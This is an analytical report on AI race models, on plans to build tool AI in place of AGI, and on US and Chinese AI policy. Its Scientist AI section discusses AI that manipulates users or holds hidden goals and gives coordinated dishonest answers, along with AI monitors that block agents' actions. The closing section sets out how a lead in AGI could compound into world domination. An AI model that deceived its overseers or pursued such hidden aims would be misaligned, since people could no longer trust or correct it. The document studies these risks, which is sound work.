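| | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
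| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams usually make a race more dangerous, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams cut corners on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors.

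More surprisingly, the race is safest when the teams don't know where they stand. A leader that can see a close rival has to cut its precautions to stay in front, while a team that doesn't know its position chooses an intermediate level of precaution. This is consistent with the importance of assurance, which concerns whether rivals are holding back, whereas the information in the table concerns how capable they are. The two are hard to separate in practice, since an inspector who checks that a laboratory has slowed down will also learn how far it has got. Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can get in the way of the trust that agreements need.

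Teams in this model cannot decline to build AGI, and one of them always finishes, however careful they all are. The model therefore cannot show what a substitute would be worth if nobody built AGI.

### Racing and pacing

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each change their speed at any time, from 0 (stopped) to 1. Safety research advances at a constant speed, *g*, which is less than 1. There is no danger until the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research. After that, a disaster can strike at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard (the rate at which disasters occur) may increase as the gap widens.

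A firm's profits grow at a rate *α* as its own capability increases and shrink at a smaller rate *β* as its rival's does. Both firms can race at full speed, or they can pace themselves by advancing only as fast as safety research. Which of these can last depends on the hazard. With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the results are:

| Hazard | Formula for the boundary | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|
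| Low: below 0.5 | (1 − *g*) × (*α* − *β*) = 0.5 | Racing only |
| Intermediate: 0.5 to 1 | Between the two boundaries | Racing or pacing |
| High: above 1 | (1 − *g*) × *α* = 1 | Pacing, but not racing |

Racing is faster than pacing by 1 − *g*, or 0.5. If both firms race, each firm's profits grow faster by half of *α* − *β*, or 0.5. When the hazard is below 0.5, both firms are better off if both race than if both pace, so neither would want an agreement to slow down. The rest of society might want one, but the firms count only their own lost profits.

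A leading firm that slows down alone gives up more, half of *α*, because its rival keeps advancing. If the hazard is greater than this loss, the leader will slow down whatever the rival does. If the hazard is between the two losses, both firms would prefer that they both slow down, but neither will do so if it expects the other to race. This is the case in the worked example where the outcome depends on assurance.

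Faster safety research lowers both boundaries, which makes pacing easier to sustain but does not guarantee it. When the hazard increases steadily with the gap, racing can remain stable even if safety research is almost as fast as AI development.

In the basic model, each firm always knows how capable its rival is. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that see a rival's model only when the rival deploys it, some time after building it. A firm can then speed up in secret and gain a lead before its rival responds. In most of the intermediate range, pacing is stable only if the delay is short enough. Pacing is unstable even with no delay when the hazard is low, and stable with any delay when the hazard is high enough.

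### When stopping is hard to see

In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh consider a different danger, which comes from developing a technology but not from using it. Two firms advance at the same speed until they stop for good. Once both have stopped, the danger ends and they keep earning from what they have built.

If each firm sees at once when the other stops, the race always ends no later than the point where a firm would stop if its rival were stuck at the same level. A firm can safely stop there because it knows the rival will notice and stop too. But if firms learn of a stop only after a delay, the firm that stops first falls behind while its rival keeps advancing, and the danger continues for both. If the delay is long enough, each firm does best to race if its rival races, and disaster is certain if both race forever. The firms could still both stop, so a long delay does not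 make disaster inevitable.

Endless racing becomes stable if firms are too slow to learn that a rival has stopped, and how slow depends on the model's parameters. In one illustration, taking the unit of time to be a year, the hazard is 1 a year, *α* is 0.5, *β* is 0.25 and firms discount the future by 10% a year. Endless racing is then stable only if firms take more than 15 years on average to learn that a rival has stopped. The limit is this long because a safe future is worth ten times a firm's current annual profit, while racing forever is worth only about 1.2 times. If the hazard were barely above 0.5, the limit would be about five years.

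Doubts about whether the rival is rational do more damage. Suppose each firm is either rational or bound to keep racing whatever happens. With the same numbers and an average delay of two years, every equilibrium ends in disaster if each firm has less than about a 9% chance of being rational. Between 9% and 17%, rational firms may either stop immediately or race forever. At 50%, the probability that two rational firms race forever is at most about 4%.

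Better monitoring can also backfire when there is little trust. If news arrives fairly quickly, a firm may prefer to keep going until it has proof that its rival has stopped, and two firms that reason this way will never stop. In the illustration, when the chance that a rival is rational is about 8%, an agreement to stop together breaks down once the average delay in learning that a rival has stopped falls below roughly two years and four months. If the delay falls further, to about seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile. A moderately good inspection system could therefore be worse than a poor one, though only when each side is already almost sure that the other is reckless.

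These results assume that the danger ends when development does. If a technology remains dangerous for as long as it exists, the rate at which the danger grows restrains firms, not its current level. A uniformly higher risk then prolongs the race, because firms that may lose everything anyway have less to lose by continuing.

### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a numerical model of a race between three laboratories. The race covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Safety research always gets 5%, and the rest is used to serve customers.

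A catastrophe at any of the three laboratories wipes out what all of them stand to gain. If there is no catastrophe, each keeps a valuable business and one also wins a commercial prize. Arriving early improves a laboratory's chance of winning the prize but does not guarantee it. A laboratory a year ahead of two equally matched rivals wins 55% of the time.

| | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
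|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two laboratories racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three laboratories, no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The common rule is the pace that would maximise the laboratories' combined gains, so even without any concern for the public they would want to go much more slowly than they do. Gan measures the difference by how much safety a month's delay has to buy. Under the common rule, it has to reduce the total hazard by only 0.25%, which is the monthly discount rate. A racing laboratory requires a reduction of

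*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π* = 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25%,

where *N* is the number of laboratories, *r* the discount rate, *κ* the effect of a month's head start on the odds of winning, and *π* the prize's share of everything at stake.

The requirement rises because each laboratory ignores the harm that its risks do to the other two, and because each wants to win the prize. Removing the prize contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If the laboratories instead start by counting the harm to their rivals, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest then closes only the remaining 39% of the gap. The contest's share depends on the order because the two forces multiply each other, and it averages 65% over both orders.

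One laboratory slowing down alone reduces the risk much less than a rule that binds all three. If one slows to 0.06% and the other two keep their speed, the chance of catastrophe falls only to about 61%, because those two still produce most of the danger. The other two would in fact slow from 50% to 35%, which lowers the chance to 57%. The total reduction is 27% of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three. For the same reason, Gan expects the White House Accord of September 2026, which sets no limit on speed, to leave the race as fast as before.

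In the model, full and immediate publication would slow the laboratories as much as the common rule would, since none could get ahead. Actual publications are delayed and incomplete, and they reach foreign rivals.

### How much of this is assumed

Gan took two of the model's inputs, the 18 months and the 75% chance of catastrophe, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumed that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on capability research, and chose the value of *κ* that makes them do so. Discounting and the disregard for rivals explain only 0.75 of the 8.25 percentage points, so the contest has to explain the rest. Gan acknowledges that this part of the result is largely built in. If real laboratories hurry for other reasons, such as prestige or government pressure, this method would count those reasons as part of the contest too.

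The results depend heavily on the assumed risk of catastrophe. If racing carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, the contest's average share of the gap falls from 65% to 44%. Below about 12%, no value of *κ* fits, apparently because laboratories would race at least that fast even without a prize. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5% to 10%. The relevant figure may well be higher, because those surveys did not cover a fast takeoff. But a developer who believes the lower figures would have little reason to slow down even if the prize disappeared.

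The model also does not fit a takeoff shorter than about 13 months. In addition, delay helps only if safety knowledge accumulates over time. Otherwise, going slowly would only prolong the danger, and laboratories would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule.

More safety work lowers the risk less than it otherwise would, because the laboratories respond by racing faster. When the safety share rises from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%, while the laboratories increase their spending on capability research to the maximum of 75%.

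### People in a simple race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited participants online, and 338 people appear in the main analysis. Each played a company developing a technology against one other company. In every round both chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. They also earned points:

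| Own choice | Points if the rival chooses Safe | Points if the rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average. Whoever was ahead at the end received 100 points, and players who tied split them. But a winner or a tied player could suffer a setback and lose everything. The risk grew with the share of Unsafe choices, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

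Over nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe would get 59 points each, but a player who always chose Safe against a rival who always chose Unsafe would get about 5. A single Unsafe choice was enough to beat a player who always chose Safe, and even in the riskiest group it added only about ten percentage points of risk in a nine-round race. The game therefore gave players a very low payoff for falling behind and a strong incentive to choose Unsafe occasionally.

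The data supported neither of the two predictions the researchers had registered in advance. People did not choose Unsafe significantly less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices.

The results about falling behind come from later, exploratory analysis. The clearest is that people copied their rivals. In the fullest statistical model, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high after the rival had done so. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step of lead reduced the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter, so players who were behind took more risks. This result was only just statistically significant, and it was not significant when the researchers left out players' first choices. When a player had just chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, the estimates point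 slightly the other way. The evidence is therefore weaker than the paper's title suggests, although people's responses to their rivals do seem to matter.

Fernández Domingos and Han varied the risk but kept the competition constant. They did not vary what a loser kept, so their study does not test how the value of being behind affects players' choices. Setbacks hurt only the player who had taken the risk, and players could not leave the race for a safer line of business.

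### What a substitute changes in these models

Gan's model gives an idea of how much the value when behind might matter. A laboratory that loses the contest still has its basic business, so what it keeps depends on how large the prize is by comparison. Gan varied the size of the prize while leaving *κ* unchanged:

| What a loser has, compared with the winner | Computing power for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
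|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% (the maximum) | 81% |
| 25% (the main case) | 50% | 75% |
| 50% | 8% | 49% |

Doubling what the loser keeps, relative to the winner, cuts research by more than four-fifths. This agrees with the effect of lower enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' model. A substitute for AGI that still earned good money after a rival won could therefore slow the race considerably, but the chance of catastrophe would remain far above the 6% under a common rule.

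The two models by Fudenberg and Koh give the opposite result. A lower *β* makes restraint harder to sustain because a firm loses less when its rival advances, and if that loss is small, both firms can profit from racing. In the earlier example with a constant hazard of 0.6, pacing is possible when *β* is 1, because the hazard is above the lower boundary of 0.5. If *β* falls to 0.5, that boundary rises to 0.75 and only racing is stable.

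The models disagree because Gan, like Armstrong and colleagues, has developers compete for a fixed prize, whereas Fudenberg and Koh let profits grow as both firms advance. Competition in the AI industry probably has both features. A substitute is more likely to slow a race if it protects the loser without making further progress more profitable for everyone. Tools that also make AGI more useful may not meet both conditions.

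None of the models includes a separate substitute for AGI that developers could choose. Gan's model comes close, because serving customers takes 45% of computing power during the race and about 95% under the common rule. But the laboratories' final payoff excludes revenue from those customers, so selling today's AI for longer adds nothing to it. Including that revenue might slow the race if customers stayed with their supplier, but it would make the prize larger if they all moved to whichever laboratory had the best model.

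In both models by Fudenberg and Koh, a firm that pauses keeps earning from its existing technology. Because its profits grow in percentage terms, doubling them all would not change its decision, but a steady income from something else would. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm wants to continue, even if its rival is about to stop, as long as the growth rate of its profits would exceed the hazard rate. Suppose it earns 100 a year from general AI, another year of development would add 10, and the hazard rate is 7% a year. Its profits would grow by 10%, so it would want to continue. If it also earned 100 a year from specialised systems, the same 10 would be growth of only 5%, and it would rather stop. The second income gives the firm more to lose in a disaster, but only if that income would survive a rival's progress.

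## Plans to build powerful tools in place of AGI

A steady income from specialised systems could make a company more willing to stop short of AGI, but someone has to build those systems, and competitors need a reason to stop there too. Three programmes from 2025 deal with competitors in different ways. Anthony Aguirre wants governments to keep AI below the level of AGI by law. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio is designing a powerful AI that has no goals, and hopes it will make an agreement between countries easier. Microsoft says it will build a "humanist superintelligence" that favours systems for particular fields, regardless of what other companies do.

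### What society would give up

All three programmes assume that tools could give people most of what they want from AGI. Some advocates of narrow AI argue this while accepting that a general system able to improve itself would probably outdo any collection of specialised ones. They object that nobody knows how to give such a system the right goals, and that greater ability makes the wrong goals more dangerous. They add that people already live well with specialised machines such as cars and planes, which can't do each other's jobs but would together have astonished anyone in the 17th century.

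How convincing this is depends on the risk from AGI. Suppose narrow AI is worth 60 to society, while AGI is worth 100 if it goes well and −1,000 if it goes badly. AGI is then the better choice only if the chance that it goes badly is below about 3.6%.

In "Engineering the future", a chapter of his essay *Keep The Future Human*, Aguirre admits that curing all diseases would take longer without AGI and calls this "a real cost". But he thinks waiting is much safer than rushing, because people could still build AGI once they knew how to do it safely, and almost everyone would still benefit. People who are already old or ill would be less likely to. The loss could also be larger than Aguirre expects if Sytsma's estimate of much slower growth with tools in place of AGI is even roughly right.

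Another objection is that one general model can cost less than many separate tools. Suppose a general model costs 1,000 to develop and 1 to adapt to each job, while a separate tool costs 20 per job. Separate tools are cheaper for up to 52 jobs, and the general model is cheaper beyond that. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) give a scientific reason to expect such savings: AI systems learn better when they learn about many fields, because knowledge of one helps with another.

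They suggest keeping some of this advantage by having a safe general system produce training data for narrow ones. A narrow system would have expert knowledge of medicine, for example, but little knowledge of persuasion or hacking. Somebody would still have to build the general system first, so this plan limits the systems most people use more than those the leading developer has.

### Aguirre's limits

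Aguirre does not expect companies to stop at tools voluntarily. He thinks they want AGI because it can replace workers one for one. He says they reason that a worker won't pay thousands of dollars a year for productivity tools, but an employer will pay that much to replace the worker. His plan therefore starts with limits on computing power, which apply to every company at once.

The limits count arithmetic operations (FLOP). No model could use more than 10^27 FLOP in total or run at more than 10^20 a second, and developers would have to report any model above 10^25 in total or 10^18 a second. When Aguirre wrote in March 2025, nobody had trained a model with 10^27 FLOP. He estimates that the speed limit is roughly equivalent to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A cluster running at that speed would reach the total limit in about 116 days.

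A model's total would include the operations used to train any other model that produced its training data. Otherwise, a developer could train a large model that exceeds the limit and then train a small one on its answers.

Aguirre would enforce the limits through the chips. Each chip would hold a secret key for signing messages, and an overseer could check its location by timing its replies, since no signal travels faster than light. The overseer would also license computing in small instalments and could shut down a cluster by refusing the next one. Only a few companies make advanced AI chips and the machines that produce them, so governments could introduce these controls without monitoring every programmer.

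Below the computing limits, the rules depend on how many of AGI's three properties a system has. The main requirement is a safety case, a documented argument that a system's risks are acceptably low:

| Tier | Type of system | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in autonomy, generality and intelligence | No requirement | No requirement |
| RT-1 | Strong in one of them | No requirement | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
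| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Government approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees a limit on the risk of major harm, plus requirements such as a permanent off-switch |
| RT-4 | Above either computing limit | Prohibited | Prohibited |

AlphaFold is an example of strong intelligence without the other two properties. A self-driving car has strong autonomy but little generality.

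Because new regulation takes years, Aguirre proposes changing liability first. The developer of a system that is highly capable, general and autonomous would be liable for harm even if it had not been careless, and executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. Developers of weak, narrow or passive systems could apply for a "safe harbour", which would return them to ordinary liability. For example, if a company would earn 100 from AGI but expected to pay 50 in damages, it would do better with a tool that earned 60, whatever its competitors did.

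Liability works less well for catastrophes, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1% risk of doing $100 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 trillion, but the company can expect to pay only $10 billion, which is 1% of its worth. Aguirre agrees that liability is the wrong way to prevent large-scale harm and that regulation eventually has to take over.

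### Rivals outside the law

A law in one country leaves its companies exposed to competitors abroad. Aguirre proposes that the United States first ask companies to stop any training run above 10^27 operations and warn that it may lift the pause if other countries do not follow. The United States, China and other countries that make advanced chips would then negotiate an agreement and set up an agency like the one that inspects nuclear sites. Countries that refused to join would lose access to the best chips.

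The agreement is meant to reassure each government about the others. But Aguirre says that at least the United States and China must first decide, each for its own reasons, that they do not want superintelligence. If they still think it would give them a decisive advantage, inspections will not remove the temptation to build it. Aguirre also notes that the world has a poor record of stopping major powers from developing a technology they badly want.

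The computing limits may also become less effective over time. The computation needed for a given level of performance in image recognition has fallen by a factor of 2.5 each year, according to a study he cites. If the same were true of the most capable models, a system that needs ten times the limit today would fit under it in about two and a half years. The agency could lower the limit, but each reduction would affect more companies and cheaper hardware.

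A greater difficulty in late 2026 is that some products may already be over the line. Aguirre counts a system as strongly autonomous if people can "easily" get it to carry out many-step tasks with little supervision. Claude Fable 5.2, which wrote six games for an improvised console after a single request, would probably qualify, and it is at least close to expert level in many fields. If so, governments would have to restrict products that companies already sell, which is harder than preventing new ones.

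### An AI that explains but does not act

Bengio and colleagues try to remove autonomy from the design itself. Their proposed Scientist AI has two parts. A world model comes up with theories that could explain what people have observed, and an inference machine uses these theories to estimate how likely an answer is. The probability of an answer *Y* to a question *X* is

P(*Y* | *X*) = Σ P(*T* | data) × P(*Y* | *X*, *T*),

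where the sum covers every theory *T*. Suppose the evidence gives one theory of a disease a 70% chance of being right and another a 30% chance. If the first implies a 90% chance that a drug will work and the second a 20% chance, the answer is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 69%. In practice there are far too many theories to add up, so a neural network would approximate the result.

The Scientist AI would try to explain what people write rather than imitate it, because people have goals and sometimes lie. It would treat the fact that somebody wrote a sentence as an observation, which it might explain by the sentence being true, or by the writer being mistaken or trying to sell something. Training would reward it for explaining fixed data well and never for what happens in the world after it answers, so it would have nothing to gain from manipulating its users. It would also keep no memory between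 questions, which would make it harder to pursue a plan over time.

The design favours simple theories, which should also help keep out hidden goals. Each extra bit needed to describe a theory halves its initial probability, so a theory with ten extra bits of instructions for a secret aim would start out 1,024 times less likely. Bengio and colleagues think an elaborate aim would need many more bits than that, but they say the threat of hidden goals needs more research.

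For scientific work, the system would look for an experiment whose result the leading theories predict differently, since that result would rule some of them out. People would run the experiment, or simulate it, and give the system the new data. This could speed up research without an agent, although the people in the laboratory would still limit the pace.

The Scientist AI could also check agents built by others. It would estimate the chance of harm from each action before the agent took it, under several plausible readings of a safety rule, and block the action if the chance was above a threshold. The threshold has to be very low for long tasks. If an agent takes 10,000 actions, each with an independent 0.01% chance of harm, the chance of at least one harmful action is about 63%. A company in a hurry could set a higher threshold and let its agents do more.

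### Competition and the way back to agents

Bengio and colleagues write that competition between companies and between countries selects for more autonomous AI, and that "the only solution" is global coordination. They do not claim that a safer design would win in the market, but they hope that agreement would become easier if people could get many of AI's benefits safely. This would correspond to raising the value of the alternative in the worked example, which made mutual restraint stable but still left each player needing assurance that others would hold back.

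Bengio and colleagues are less hopeful about the Scientist AI's value to those who have fallen behind. Someone who used AI to create a dangerous virus might need only to release it, while the defenders would have to test, manufacture and distribute a vaccine, however quickly their own AI designed it. Bengio and colleagues therefore say a safe superintelligent agent may eventually be necessary for defence. One purpose of the Scientist AI is to find out whether anyone can build such an agent, so their alternative to AGI might become a more careful way of developing it.

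A user could turn the Scientist AI into an agent, as with a language model, by repeatedly asking it for the next step, carrying out that step and reporting the result. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this danger and say that preventing it would take technical safeguards, security and law. Aguirre also admits that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that people can't make autonomous. They all therefore accept much of Gwern's argument that tools tend to become agents, and both plans need rules to prevent this.

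### What LawZero has built

Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, is developing the Scientist AI in Montreal. By July 2026 the project had produced more theory than technology. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced a mathematical argument that, under stated conditions, training is extremely unlikely to produce a predictor with dangerous hidden goals. According to the argument, the system would have to give many coordinated dishonest answers to do serious harm, and training would penalise the errors this required.

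The argument depends on assumptions that LawZero has so far only proposed experiments to test. It does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or agents built on top of the predictor. LawZero is already researching such agents.

LawZero had about 40 staff that month and had not settled on a product, according to *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026). It was first aiming to build a safety check that other companies could attach to their models, though one executive said LawZero might eventually offer an alternative to ChatGPT or Claude. The chip maker Nvidia gave it computing power to train and test core components (LawZero, 2026), which suggests that a full Scientist AI was still some way off.

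Selling a safety check avoids direct competition with frontier developers, but it could make their agents more attractive. Patriquin reports that major insurers have been reluctant to cover losses caused by AI, and that fear of such losses has slowed businesses' use of AI. For example, if an agent is worth 100 to a customer but causes expected losses of 30, its net value is 70. A check that costs 5 and cuts those losses to 5 raises the net value to 90. This makes the customer safer but also gives the developer a stronger incentive to build the next agent.

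LawZero's executive director, Sam Ramadori, told Patriquin that the staff would open champagne if other companies' models became so safe that nobody bought LawZero's product. A company that has to repay its investors can hardly welcome losing its customers.

### Microsoft's humanist superintelligence

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now runs Microsoft AI, presented his alternative as a company strategy. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) says Microsoft rejects "narratives about a race to AGI" and wants systems that solve particular problems, with limits on their autonomy. He argues that superintelligent systems for separate fields would be easier to control than one that could do everything.

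His main evidence is MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses difficult cases published in The New England Journal of Medicine. He reports that it diagnosed 85% of them correctly, while doctors managed at most about 20% and ordered many more expensive tests. However, the doctors had to work without colleagues or reference books. MAI-DxO is also an "orchestrator" that coordinates AI models, and it achieved its best result using o3, a general model from OpenAI. The test shows how useful a specialised product can be, but it is poor evidence that Microsoft could do without general AI.

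Suleyman also wants an AI companion for everyone that can teach, support and "get things done". Such a companion would need to be general rather than narrow, and the more it did for its user, the more autonomous it would have to be.

Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) instead interpreted the announcement as a sign that Microsoft wanted to catch up in the race to build AGI. Suleyman told Fortune (2025) that a new agreement with OpenAI had just left Microsoft "free to pursue our own superintelligence" while it continued to work with OpenAI. He wanted his team to work at the "absolute frontier" of AI research, but expected it to take several years to get there.

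The team's first releases, in April 2026, were models for transcription, speech and images, which VentureBeat described as competition for OpenAI and Google. In June it announced seven models, including its first reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1. eWeek's *Microsoft AI CEO* reports that Suleyman called them "the basic building blocks of a superintelligence" and said Microsoft had to be able to train its own models at the frontier. Microsoft AI's *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026), from Microsoft's developer conference the same day, still described the company's aim as humanist superintelligence.

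In *Building a hill-climbing machine*, Suleyman (2026) expects the computing power used to train frontier models to increase another thousandfold within three years. Even from the level at which Aguirre would require a report, that increase would bring training to ten times his limit.

Microsoft therefore appears to behave much like Google, an AGI developer that also sells specialised products. Suleyman may well be sincere in preferring human control, and that preference could still affect what Microsoft allows its models to do. But he has not named an ability that Microsoft will refuse to build or a limit that outsiders could check. He acknowledges "immense competitive pressure" and a collective action problem in which less safe models may develop faster, and says that solving it will take coordination between companies and governments. Without that coordination, his approach gives rivals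 little reason to slow down.

### When tools are enough for a firm

Microsoft is a useful test because it had an unusually good substitute for building its own frontier models. It has early access to OpenAI's best models and earns a great deal from other software. Suleyman still wants "self-sufficiency", which suggests that Salant's point about transferring patents does not fully apply to AI. If it did, Microsoft could have let OpenAI pay for the race and bought the results. A rival's model is worth less as a substitute when the rival can change the price or end the arrangement. France similarly did not want its defence to depend on an American president.

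A society that uses good tools could be better off than one that takes a large risk with AGI, even if the company selling the tools goes bankrupt. Suppose a tool saves a hospital 100 a year and its maker charges 40. If a competitor's general agent saves the hospital 150 and costs 60, switching raises the hospital's net savings from 60 to 90, and the toolmaker loses the sale.

A toolmaker with private medical data, regulatory approval and a product that hospitals already use routinely might keep its customers even after a better general system appeared. A frontier developer has less protection, because its main product is a general model and customers can often switch to another one. It could also invest in specialised systems, but its existing business would still be at risk.

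Aguirre's plan would protect both kinds of company, since no competitor could legally sell the hospital an unsafe general agent. Under his limits, selling tools could be enough for a firm even if the tools brought in less than AGI would have. The protection would last only as long as the law covered every serious competitor, including those in other countries.

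## The United States and China: AGI or applications

American officials who argue against slowing AI development usually point to China, which they assume is also trying to build AGI as fast as it can. But Chinese government policy concentrates on getting AI into factories, hospitals and offices, which seems to show a preference for something short of AGI. If so, the United States may be racing a country that would settle for useful applications instead of AGI.

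### China's AI Plus policy

In August 2025 China's cabinet, the State Council, published a policy called AI Plus. Its headline targets are for adoption rather than capability. The policy aims for more than 70% adoption of new kinds of smart devices and AI agents by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. That October, the Communist Party's recommendations for the 2026–2030 five-year plan called for fully implementing AI Plus and seizing the "commanding heights" of AI applications in industry.

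AI Plus promotes agents, so it is not a plan for tool AI, and it does not rule out AGI. In April 2023 the Chinese Communist Party's Politburo had told officials to attach importance to "general artificial intelligence", though the Chinese term can also mean general-purpose models such as those used in chatbots.

Some Chinese companies are much more explicit about wanting AGI. Liang Wenfeng, who founded the AI developer DeepSeek, told an interviewer in 2024 that the company's goal was AGI. In 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI only a starting point on the way to superintelligence. The government has not visibly discouraged them, and Xi Jinping invited Liang to a meeting with business leaders in February 2025. So although the government talks mostly about applications, those applications run on models from companies that want AGI.

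### Whether chips force the choice

A shortage of chips may explain part of the government's preference. The United States restricts sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, and Liang said in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem was the chip embargo, not money. Suppose a country has 100 units of computing power and needs 70 to run AI for its factories and hospitals, leaving 30 for developing better models. A rival with 500 units and the same needs has 430 left, so five times the computing power gives it about 14 times as much for research. The first country might reasonably concentrate on applications even if it wanted AGI as much as its rival did.

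China's decisions about buying more chips are one way to tell a preference from a constraint. Nvidia's H200 is the best chip it can buy with an American licence. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind. A government that expected AGI within a few years, and thought the first country to build it would dominate the rest, would be unlikely to turn down good chips. China's behaviour makes more sense if it cares more about independence, or expects the competition to last for decades.

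Chinese companies seem keener on foreign computing power. Some rent it from data centres abroad, and in November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule to restrict this. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

### What analysts make of China's aims

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They also cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attributes the claim that China is racing to superintelligence almost entirely to people and organisations associated with the United States.

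Xi's public position fits this reading. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that Xi has urged countries to use open-source AI and proposed an open-source community for the BRICS group of emerging economies. A government that thought its best models were about to give it world domination would probably not encourage companies to give them away. But giving models away also makes sense for a country that is behind, because it wins users and makes it harder for the leading country's companies to charge high prices.

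William Hannas and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argued in 2025 that China is pursuing general AI by several routes, some of which depend less on large language models. If they are right, an analyst who looks only for very large training runs could miss part of the effort. Public statements are also weak evidence about secret programmes. The Soviet Union, for example, hid its biological weapons work inside a pharmaceutical organisation.

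The evidence suggests that the Chinese government has not made AGI its main goal but has kept the option open. AI Plus increases demand for chips, data centres and engineers, which would also be useful for AGI. China could therefore switch to pursuing AGI faster than a country starting from nothing, so its current preference for applications gives the United States only limited assurance.

### American policy

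In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The government has not set up such a programme. President Donald Trump's order launching the Genesis Mission in November 2025 compared it to the Manhattan Project, but the mission's purpose was to use AI to speed up scientific research. So far, the American government has mostly left AGI to companies and tried to keep obstacles out of their way.

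Advocates of removing those obstacles often cite China. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, gives the name "Regulation Sacrifice" to the underlying belief that a country must give up safety rules to win. Supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws warned that the United States would lose to China without it. The House of Representatives passed the ban, but Congress did not enact it. OpenAI told the government in 2025 that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". That year's AI Action Plan called it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race".

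Trump and Bessent used similar language in 2026. In September, as some company leaders called for a slower pace, Trump said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In November, he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States would not allow "globalist regulation" of AI. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying there was "no turning back" and that American laboratories were "our shield" against foreign AI.

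The administration now calls all AI "superintelligence", or SI, so these statements do not show that it is aiming for AI far beyond the best humans. Bessent's shield is partly a defence against Chinese models that hackers already use in cyberattacks. A country could want that protection even if AGI were impossible.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) say in *Against racing to AGI* that a state is racing if it acts mainly to reach AGI before others. Such a state avoids slowing itself down and tries to slow its rivals. The United States has done much of both, but not consistently. Rendall and colleagues point out that a racing government would be unlikely to have loosened its chip controls to let China buy Nvidia's H200 chips.

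### The case for racing

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for racing. He argued that superintelligence would bring a decisive economic and military advantage, and that the survival of the free world would depend on democracies building it first.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum break this position down into four assumptions: that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever alone controls it gains a "decisive strategic advantage" (enough power to dominate the world), that a country's security depends on who gets that advantage, and that some other country is racing to build AGI or probably will.

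The second assumption depends on a series of steps. AGI could do most work, including AI research, and a country could run a very large number of copies of it. If the copies improved the next generation of AI, which then made further improvements, a small lead could quickly become a large one. The leading country would then turn its economic and technological superiority into military power. An authoritarian government with that much power might use it to make its rule permanent, at home and abroad.

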